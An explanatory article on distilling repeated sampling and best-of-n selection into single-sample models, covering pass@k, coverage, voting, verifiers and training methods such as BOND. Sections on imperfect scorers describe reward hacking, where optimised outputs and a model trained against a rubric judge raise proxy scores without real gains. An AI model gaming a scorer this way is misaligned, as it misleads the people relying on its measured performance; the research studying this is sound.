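# Distilling repeated sampling and refinement into smaller models

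## What it means to sample, select and distil

A language model often gets more questions right when it answers each one many times and something picks the best answer, or when it revises its answer after feedback. The extra attempts cost money on every question. Developers therefore distil the process by collecting the improved answers once and training a model to produce similar ones at the first attempt. That model may be the one that wrote the answers or a smaller, cheaper one.

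### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over every answer it could write. A *sample* is one complete answer drawn at random from that distribution. Two samples for the same arithmetic problem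 may differ at an early token, and because later tokens depend on earlier ones, one sample may end at the right number while the other does not.

A setting called the temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most probable token. In the same example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in theory it gives the same answer every time. However, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes a rerun of four models with greedy decoding and identical settings on 6,596 wordings of school mathematics problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, because the software that runs the models is not perfectly repeatable.

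Average scores hide much of this variation. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, tested each model three times on every benchmark with sampling switched on. Almost 90% of the scores varied by less than one point, though on one test of 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. Even when a model's average is stable, chance can determine whether it gets a particular question right on a given run, and repeated sampling takes advantage of this.

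### Counting successes and picking answers

The chance that one sample is correct is *pass@1*. The chance that at least one of k samples is correct is *pass@k*. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The appendix to *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) accordingly gives the formula for one problem as

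pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

How much this helps depends heavily on p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's programming model Codex on 164 hand-written problems. A single sample solved the three problems printed in the paper with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, sixteen samples would raise the first to almost 100%, the second to 95% and the third to only 8%. The average of pass@k over a set of problems is the set's *coverage*, which cannot be calculated from average pass@1 alone. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample. If every problem had had that same chance of being solved, a hundred samples would have solved nearly all of them. They solved 70.2%, because the chance of success on many problems was close to zero.

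Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a larger batch. They draw n samples, count the correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples from that batch that contain at least one correct answer. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and showed that putting the observed success rate into the formula above gives a biased estimate. The samples must be separate attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to a misuse in which n is the number of test cases that a single program faces, which measures something else.

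A correct answer among a hundred is of little use unless it can be picked out. A *selector* is the method used to pick an answer. It can be a suite of software tests, a reward model (a second model trained to score answers), a majority vote, or the model's own judgement. A *verifier* is a selector that judges whether a single answer is correct. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. When Chen and colleagues drew a hundred samples and used the test suite to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the sample whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, it solved 44.5%, which is about 7 of the roughly 40 percentage points that could be gained. The 77.5% is a ceiling because they used the same tests to choose the answers and to grade them.

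Besides sampling and selection, a model can use *refinement*, where it produces a new answer after seeing an earlier attempt and often feedback on that attempt. A model combined with any of these methods is an *amplified system*.

### What the training does

*Fine-tuning* means training a model further on a chosen set of examples. For each token in an example answer, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability that the model gives to that token given the text before it. In *distillation* the examples come from a *teacher*, and the model that learns to reproduce them is the *student*. The teacher can be a larger model or an amplified system.

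*KL divergence* expresses how far apart two probability distributions are. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, a glossary by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, give it as

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It is zero when P and Q are identical. As an example, let P be right 60% of the time and Q 20% of the time, and ignore everything about the answers except whether they are right. Then D(P‖Q) is 0.38 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping the two gives 0.33, so the direction of comparison matters. The measure belongs here because distillation reduces it: Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that the usual training loss against a teacher's probabilities equals a constant plus the KL divergence from teacher to student.

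*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* needs a checker but no teacher. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, describes how the model samples answers and a fixed function checks them, giving each correct answer a set reward and every other answer zero. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model generates the next round of samples.

### From ensembles to generated answers

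In an early example of distillation, Rich Caruana and collaborators trained a compact network in 2006 to mimic an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named and generalised the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the possible labels, including the wrong ones. Given a picture of a BMW, an image classifier might assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far smaller one to "carrot", and such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises.

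One of their experiments shows how much can pass through this channel. They removed every image of the digit 3 from the data on which a student learned to copy a teacher. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After the researchers corrected one number, the student's general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of them. (They chose the correction by looking at test performance, which flatters the result somewhat.)

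Unlike with digits, nobody can list the probability of every possible sentence. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, avoided this problem in machine translation by training the student on the teacher's translations as if a human had written them. The teacher produced one translation per sentence by beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step and returns the one with the highest probability. The student needs only the teacher's text, not its probabilities, so the method carried over easily to large language models. In 2023, Stanford researchers created Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 demonstrations from an OpenAI model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the Alpaca data at around 10 million tokens and a 2025 successor, OpenThoughts 3, at around 10 billion.

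Recent models also use *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher grades each token. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models whose developers use newer forms of teacher-student training. In *self-distillation*, the teacher and student start from the same model. Distillation is usually only one part of training. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert writes that developers mainly use it near the start, when a stronger model's answers give the student an initial way of reasoning. They then generate and filter more answers and run extensive reinforcement learning, and he thinks distillation contributes a shrinking share of final performance.

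### One problem from start to finish

If a model solves a mathematics problem 20% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is 36% with two samples, 59% with four, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen (1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 0.972). On average, the sixteen samples contain about three correct answers and thirteen wrong ones.

The problem comes from a training collection, so the developer already knows the correct answer. A short program compares the last line of each sample with that answer and keeps one sample that matches. If all sixteen are wrong, it keeps nothing. The model, the sampling and the checker together form an amplified system that succeeds about 97% of the time and uses sixteen times as much compute as a single attempt, plus the compute for checking.

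The developer repeats this for thousands of other problems, producing a file of questions, each with a correct worked solution, and then fine-tunes a model on the file. Here the student is the same model that wrote the solutions. Training makes those solutions more probable, and it should also make correct solutions to other problems more probable where the problems share methods. Only the effect on other problems matters much, because a student can do well on a problem it trained on by memorising the solution. The proper test uses new problems that the model also solved about 20% of the time before training.

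Suppose, for illustration, that the student now solves 60% of these problems with one sample. Sampling and checking raised the solve rate from 20% to 97%, a gain of 77 points. The student keeps 40 of those points, so its *retained gain* is about 52%. The student also works where no checker exists, because it gives only one answer. Users' questions usually come without a known result, so the amplified system would need some other, probably weaker, selector to choose among its sixteen answers.

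### Two different savings

The student in this example uses a sixteenth as much compute per question as the amplified system, assuming its answers are no longer than before. The saving comes entirely from drawing fewer samples, since the model is the same size. A developer could instead fine-tune a smaller model on the same file. If each of its samples took a tenth as much compute, the total per question would fall to 1/160 of the amplified system's. The factor of sixteen comes from removing the search and the factor of ten from using a smaller model, and a student can achieve either without the other. The term "distillation" often obscures this difference, because it commonly means training a small model on a large one's outputs, whether or not the large one did any searching.

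Hinton and colleagues reduced the number of model evaluations in one experiment and the size of the model in another. In speech recognition, averaging ten models of identical size raised the share of correctly classified sound frames from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single student of the same size reached 60.8%, keeping 86% of the improvement with one evaluation instead of ten. On handwritten digits, a single large teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after learning from the teacher's probabilities. Part of that improvement may have come from regularisation, which protects against overfitting, because the network with 146 errors was trained without any.

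Kim and Rush's translation experiments show both savings, and their speed measurements let a reader separate the two. The scores below are BLEU scores for English-to-German translation, which measure overlap with a human translation. The search kept five candidates at a time.

| Model | Search | Words per second | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (221 million weights) | yes | 101.9 | 19.5 |
| Large | no | 425.5 | 17.7 |
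| Large, after training on selected translations | no | 425.5 | 19.6 |
| Small (84 million weights), ordinary training | no | 1,051.3 | 14.7 |
| Small, after distillation | no | 1,051.3 | 18.9 |

Dropping the search made the large model about 4.2 times faster, and switching to the small model gave a further 2.5-fold gain, for a roughly tenfold speed-up overall. After training, the large model without search matched the quality it had reached with search, while the small model fell 0.6 points short.

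The large model improved to 19.6 by training on its own translations, but human translations were used to select them. To build the training data, Kim and Rush ran a wider search with 35 candidates and picked the one closest to a human translation of the same sentence, rather than the one the search ranked first.

In the mathematics problem, too, when the distilled model answers correctly at the first attempt, it is hard to tell how much of that ability it had to begin with and how much came from the search, the checker or the teacher. Before any training, the model wrote a correct solution one time in five, which suggests that the ability lay in its original weights. But a single sample would usually have been wrong, so the search contributed something, and without the checker nobody could have told the three good solutions from the thirteen bad ones. If a larger model had written the solutions,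 the student might have learned methods that it could hardly have produced alone, much as the digit classifier learned to recognise threes from a teacher that had seen them.

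## What repeated sampling adds, and what selection can recover

In the worked example above, every problem had the same 20% chance of success and a program could identify the right answer. Real collections mix problems that a model nearly always solves with others that it almost never does, and many have no answer key. The mix determines how often repeated sampling produces at least one correct answer, but only the correct answers that the selector picks out can be used or passed on to a student model.

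### From one problem to a collection

Coverage averages the pass@k formula over the N problems in a collection, where pᵢ is the chance of success on problem i:

coverage(k) = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in half of a test set and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 is 10%. With sixteen samples per problem, it solves about 97% of the solvable half, so its coverage is about 49% and can never exceed 50%. A model with a 10% chance on every problem has the same pass@1, but its coverage approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

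| Samples per problem | Half at 20%, half at 0% | All at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 30% | 34% |
| 16 | 49% | 81% |
| 64 | just under 50% | 99.9% |

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, with two or more samples, a collection of problems of mixed difficulty always has lower coverage than a uniform one with the same pass@1. The hardest problems limit how fast coverage grows. If the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where k is the number of samples and α is small when many problems are nearly hopeless. With α = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original number. If every problem had p = 0.2, about three extra samples would halve it each time.

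*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) calls the cases where p is exactly zero *blind spots*. No selector can help there, because no sample is correct. But a plateau in measured coverage does not prove that a model has blind spots, because after a thousand samples, a problem with a one-in-a-million chance of success usually looks the same as an impossible one.

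### Up to ten thousand samples

The best-known measurements date from 2024 and use models that are long outdated. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested models on five tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs that a program can check (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite). For the first four, they drew 10,000 samples per problem from Meta's Llama 3 models. For the software repairs, they drew 250 samples per problem from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, and each sample was a whole session of reading and editing code.

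Coverage rose on all five tasks. On the software repairs it went from 15.9% to 56%, when the best system limited to one attempt scored 43%. Some very weak models also made large gains. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming contests, and the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. However, no Pythia model solved any contest problem in 10,000 tries. For most models and tasks, coverage roughly followed the curve exp(a kᵇ), with a and b fitted to each case, although some of the formal-proof results fitted poorly.

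Several attempts with a cheap model could also cost less than one with an expensive model. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of the software issues for $10.80 in total, while one GPT-4o attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39. However, the comparison favours repeated sampling because it counts an issue as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, which someone with a new bug would not have. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests could also give different results for the same repair.

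Some newer models solve more tasks with a single sample and get most of the benefit of repeated sampling from the first few. Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 67.0% of them with one sample and 79.0% with at least one of eight samples, but sixteen samples raised this coverage only to 79.2%. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) reports that across six models and four benchmarks, coverage with 32 samples exceeded pass@1 by 14.4 points on average, with the largest gaps for smaller models on harder tests.

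A weak model does not necessarily gain much from repeated sampling, because it may keep repeating the same mistake. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B answered difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond in batches of five samples. All five answers were the same in 87.5% of the batches, and a perfect selector could have raised accuracy by only three points. For a weaker 9-billion-parameter model, the gain would have been less than one point.

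### Why voting stops helping

Without a checker, one simple way to choose among samples is a *majority vote*, which groups them by final answer and returns the most common one. Despite the name, the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. The vote works when a model's mistakes are spread over many different answers. For example, a correct answer with 30% of the samples wins if no wrong answer has more than 10%.

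Voting fails when samples give the same wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose one wrong answer has 40% of the probability, the right answer has 30%, and the rest is spread over many others. In a hundred samples, the wrong answer gets about 40 votes and the right one about 30. That lead of ten votes is only slightly larger than the typical random variation in the difference, about eight votes, so the right answer still wins roughly one time in nine. In a thousand samples, the expected lead is 100 votes and the typical variation is only 26, so the right answer wins less than once in 10,000 times. A single sample would be right 30% of the time, so voting over more samples lowers accuracy on this problem, even though the chance that at least one sample is correct passes 97% after only ten.

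Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They measured the effect on 500 MATH problems, drawing 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Coverage reached 88%, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The correct answer had a majority of the samples on only 20% of the problems, so most of the problems that voting got right were ones where the correct answer won without a majority because the errors were spread across different answers.

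More elaborate voting can help a little. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 samples per question from Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. They split the samples into 16 groups of eight and took a vote within each group. A majority vote among the groups answered 40.7% of the questions correctly. Giving more weight to groups whose samples agreed, and transferring the votes of divided groups to groups with similar reasoning, raised this to 42.2%. A perfect selector among the 16 group votes would have reached 44.7%. That figure understates how many questions had a correct answer among the 128 samples, because the group votes had already discarded correct answers that were outvoted within their group.

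Brown and colleagues also tried a reward model, both alone and to weight votes. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the highest accuracy from any of their selection methods rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The results below show how differently selectors can perform. The last column is each selector's improvement over one sample, divided by the improvement a perfect selector would have made.

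| Model and test | Samples | One sample | Selector's accuracy | Coverage | Gain recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 256 | 27% | 45% (vote) | 88% | 30% | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% (vote) | 100% | 43% | Bay and Yearick, from the logs of Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% (model-based judges) | 79.0% | 78% | Sunkaraneni and colleagues |
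| Qwen3.6-35B, GPQA-Diamond | 5 | 47.6% | 46.0% (vote) | 50.7% | negative | *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* |

In the last case, a language model acting as judge did no better than the vote. It chose a correct answer in 5 of the 18 batches where the first sample was wrong and a later one was right, but it rejected a correct first sample in 15 others.

### When a model judges better than it generates

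A model could also mark its own samples. This helps only if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, express as the *generation-verification gap*. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of samples from a generator f. A judge g scores those samples, and the scores determine which to keep or how much weight to give each one. The gap is

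gap(f, g) = J(f, reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

Suppose 40 of 100 samples are correct, and the judge keeps 50, of which 30 are correct. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 points. A judge that kept samples at random would have a gap of zero on average. Because a strong generator leaves little room for improvement, Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the distance to a perfect score. In this example, the relative gap is 20/60, or one third.

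They drew 128 samples per problem from Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pre-trained, and had each model judge its own answers. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from most methods of judging, even when they could solve some of the problems. With the more stable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training. When they swapped judges and generators, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, presumably because a strong generator's mistakes are harder to spot. The size threshold is not absolute, since one method with a well-chosen cut-off gave even the smallest Qwen-2 model a gap of 3.4 points.

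The type of task also mattered. On factual questions, Qwen-2 models of every size gained less than one point from judging their own answers, since a model that does not know a fact has little to check an answer against. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the models with up to 7 billion parameters also gained almost nothing, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. A task that is easy to check in principle gives no advantage to a model that cannot carry out the check. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and judging its own answers added 17 points. These models are old, so the sizes at which self-judging began to work are a poor guide to current models.

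Repeated voting can make a mediocre judge accurate. If a judge prefers the right answer in a pair 60% of the time, the majority of 25 independent votes is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a general version of this result and use it to explain why comparing candidates in pairs worked well for GPT-5.4 nano. The proof requires the judge to be better than chance on every pair of a right and a wrong answer. When the judge finds a wrong answer more convincing than the right one, more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong, as in a majority vote among samples.

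Selection also depends on the information available to the judge. In another experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a fixed set of repairs from Qwen3.6-27B, with coverage of 79.2%, and changed only the judge's information. Giving the judge access to the software repository raised its accuracy on pairs from 54% to 59%, the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%, and the share of the possible gain recovered from 24% to 40%. Because the repairs did not change, the whole improvement came from better selection.

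### How larger batches exploit an imperfect scorer

Drawing more samples raises the chance of including a correct answer, but by the same formula it also raises the chance of including a wrong answer that the selector scores highly. Suppose one sample in a thousand is wrong but has some feature that gets it the highest score. A batch of ten contains such an answer about 1% of the time, a batch of a thousand 63% of the time, and a batch of 10,000 almost always. Whenever the batch contains one, best-of-n returns it, even if there are hundreds of good answers in the same batch.

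Software tests have a similar weakness. If 1% of a model's programs are correct and 2% are wrong but pass the tests, sampling until something passes returns a correct program one time in three. A bigger budget makes it more likely that some program passes, but the chance that the passing program is correct stays at one in three. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They selected programs with the original tests and graded them with a much larger hidden set. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the first set and failed the second. Some did this so often that even unlimited sampling could not match a single GPT-4o answer.

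They then assigned a value to each correct program and a penalty to each undetected error. Even with no penalty for sampling itself, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for errors was high enough, the best choice for a weak model was to make no attempts.

Reward models produce a score rather than a pass or fail, and the damage from relying on them can grow with n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model defined the true quality of an answer and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from 90,000 of those labels. Best-of-n then picked the answer with the highest proxy score, and the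 researchers looked up its gold score. As n increased, the gold score rose at first and later fell, following

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. The divergence grows slowly with n, from about 6 nats at n = 1,000 to about 10 at n = 60,000. The constant α describes the early improvement and β the growing damage, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the entire gain has disappeared. The researchers settled on the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

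Simple random error would not produce such a fall. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is a real gain in quality, so choosing the highest-scoring answer still helps. A decline requires more harmful errors, such as ones concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in some constructed cases the loss relative to an ideal policy grows at least in proportion to the scorer's error times the square root of n.

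More training data for the scorer raises the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and values of n up to 8,192, and increased the number of labelled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score across all values of n rose linearly with √(log M), which grows by only about 40% over this 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

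The same thing can happen when a model trains on the scores instead of using them to select. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply, while those from a panel of stronger judges improved much less and then levelled off. With a more accurate training judge, the two sets of scores stayed close together. All these experiments used another model as the true standard, so they show how one scorer diverges from a better one, and only indirectly how either diverges from human judgement.

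### A random typist with a perfect checker

With a perfect checker, selection is no longer a problem and the result depends only on coverage. But Brown and colleagues point out that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every text some probability above zero has perfect coverage. Random typing meets that condition, and so does an ordinary language model unless its sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. The blind spots in the earlier example were therefore an idealisation. In practice, coverage would stay near 50% over a very large number of samples before rising further.

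The typist needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is the probability of typing the answer in one attempt. With 30 keys, a particular 20-character answer has a probability of 1 in 30²⁰, so the typist needs about 3.5 × 10²⁹ attempts on average. At a billion attempts per second, that would take roughly eleven trillion years.

When answers are short, however, random guessing can cover many problems. Every answer on AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guesses from this range would cover about 3% of the problems with 32 guesses per problem, 63% with 1,000 and more than 99.99% with 10,000. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 16 random guesses per question would cover 99% of the questions. In both cases, guessing requires no knowledge of the subject, and only the checker distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

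This casts doubt on the 57% that Pythia-160M reached on MATH with 10,000 samples. The benchmark checks only the final answer, often a short number or expression, so some of the successes may have been lucky guesses. A working contest program is too long to guess, which would fit with the Pythia models' complete failure on that task. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct school-mathematics answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found it sound in more than 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely solved. Guessing was evidently not the main explanation for those answers, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct was far stronger than Pythia, so the same may not be true of Pythia.

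*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) avoids the difficulty by defining coverage as the share of problems that a model solves with at least a stated probability. The model that solves half its problems 20% of the time has a coverage of 50% at a threshold of 10%, and zero at a threshold of 30%. More samples make the estimate more precise without raising the true value. The AIME guesser, with a one-in-a-thousand chance on every problem, scores zero at either threshold.

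Ordinary coverage has no such threshold, so the number of samples has to serve that purpose. This matters when researchers use pass@k to argue about whether training has given a model new abilities. Eight samples from GPT-5.4 nano cover 79% of a set of software repairs that no random typist could complete in the lifetime of the universe, which is strong evidence of ability. Coverage without a stated sample budget is not evidence of ability, because the typist would also reach 100% with enough samples and a perfect checker.

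## The best-of-n distribution and training a model to match it

Best-of-n returns one answer per question, and that answer is partly random, so best-of-n has its own probability distribution over answers, just as a single model does. A short formula gives this distribution from the original model's probabilities and the scorer's ranking. In 2024, three research groups used the formula to train models whose single samples resemble best-of-n winners.

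### How best-of-n changes the probabilities

Let π(y) be the original model's probability of writing the answer y, and let F(y) be the chance that a fresh sample from the model scores no higher than y. The median answer has F = 0.5, and one that outscores 90% of samples has F = 0.9. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and each answer is so improbable that the n samples almost never include it twice.

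Best-of-n returns y when one sample is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n samples could be y, each with probability π(y), and the chance that all the others score lower is F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. The best-of-n probability is therefore

πₙ(y) = n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · π(y)

Selection multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's rank. With n = 4, the factor is 4 for the very best answers, 0.5 for the median answer and 0.004 for one at the tenth percentile. The factor never exceeds n, so an answer that the model writes once in a million samples comes out of best-of-16 at most once in 62,500 attempts. Best-of-n also can't produce an answer that the model never writes. A student that matched this distribution perfectly would have the same limits.

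The same reasoning gives the *win rate*, which is how often the best-of-n answer outscores one ordinary sample. Suppose we draw n + 1 samples, using the first n for best-of-n and the last as the ordinary sample. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the ordinary sample wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of the factor n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ over the answers that best-of-n returns. That average equals ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln F. For ordinary samples, F is spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a sample is as likely to land in one percentile as in any other. The winner has the largest of n such numbers, and the average logarithm of the largest is −1/n. Hence

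D(πₙ‖π) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Factor for the best answers | Factor for a middling answer | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.193 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.636 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.06 | 89% | 1.204 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.0005 | 94% | 1.835 |

A win rate measures how often one answer scores higher than another, but not by how much. Best-of-16 can win 94% of the time even on a problem where every sample is wrong.

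The divergence matters because it indicates how far selection has moved the model from its original behaviour, including behaviour the scorer ignores. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate possible at each level of divergence. The ideal distribution is proportional to π(y) · e^(c · F(y)), where a larger c permits a larger divergence. The win rate of best-of-n is within one percentage point of this ideal for every n, and the gap is largest at n = 2. Best-of-n is therefore an attractive training target if the scorer's ranking is right.

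### When the divergence formula is only an upper bound

Many papers treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the original model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, and that the true value can be much lower when samples repeat. Its simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. With sixteen samples, best-of-n almost always returns the better answer, raising its probability from 0.5 to nearly 1. The true divergence is about ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula gives 1.835. As n grows, the formula's value rises without limit, but the true divergence stays below ln 2.

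Beirami and colleagues allow for repeats by replacing the density with F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F⁻(y) is the chance that a new sample scores strictly lower than y. They show that the error in the simple divergence formula is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. Long mathematical solutions should usually meet that condition, but short factual answers do not. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B model for the capital of France, the formula already overestimated the divergence at around 20 samples.

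Repeats also lower the win rate if a tie counts as half a win. In the example with two answers, the win rate approaches 75% instead of 100%.

### Forward and backward divergence

A student rarely matches its target exactly, so the measure of mismatch used in training affects which answers it learns to give. The *forward* divergence, D(πₙ‖student), averages over the answers that best-of-n returns. It is large when the student gives some of them too little probability, so minimising it favours a student that covers every kind of good answer. The *backward* divergence, D(student‖πₙ), averages over the student's own answers. It is large when the student often gives answers that best-of-n would rarely return, so minimising it favours a student that concentrates on answers best-of-n is likely to return, even if it misses other good ones.

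As an illustration, let the target give 49% to each of two good answers, A and B, and 2% to a bad one.

| Student | A | B | Bad answer | Forward divergence | Backward divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Narrow | 97% | 1% | 2% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

The broad student is much closer to the target by the forward measure, although it gives the bad answer 40% of the time. The narrow student is closer by the backward measure, although it almost never gives answer B. A user who sees one answer would prefer the narrow student, but its loss of variety matters more if the developer plans to sample it repeatedly.

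### Three ways to train the student

To minimise the forward divergence, the developer draws n answers to each question from the original model, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the student on it. This requires no formula for the best-of-n distribution, because the highest-scoring answers are samples from it.

The backward divergence requires the student to write answers during training, and here the formula is useful. Inserting it into the definition of the divergence and dropping a constant leaves a quantity for the student to maximise:

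(n − 1) · (average of ln F over the student's answers) − D(student‖π)

This is a reinforcement learning problem with ln F as the reward and a penalty for drifting away from the original model. A larger n puts more weight on the reward. The logarithm makes the penalty for bad answers much larger than the bonus for excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 50th raises ln F by 3.9, while moving from the 50th to the 99th raises it by only 0.7. Since F depends only on rank, stretching or compressing the scores without reordering them doesn't change the reward. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *BOND* that these properties make the method harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning on the scores. But using ranks doesn't help when the scorer ranks a bad answer first.

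BOND, a method from Google DeepMind, minimises a weighted average of the two divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence. At each step, BOND fine-tunes the student on best-of-n winners and also has it generate answers. To estimate F for one of the student's answers, BOND compares its score with those of fresh samples from the original model and takes the share of samples that score no higher. Sessa and colleagues used 16 such samples per question in their first experiments.

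Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise only the backward divergence, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, they estimate F by scoring a batch of the original model's answers to each question and storing the results. After that, n is only a number in the formula, so raising it from 10 to 100 requires no more samples.

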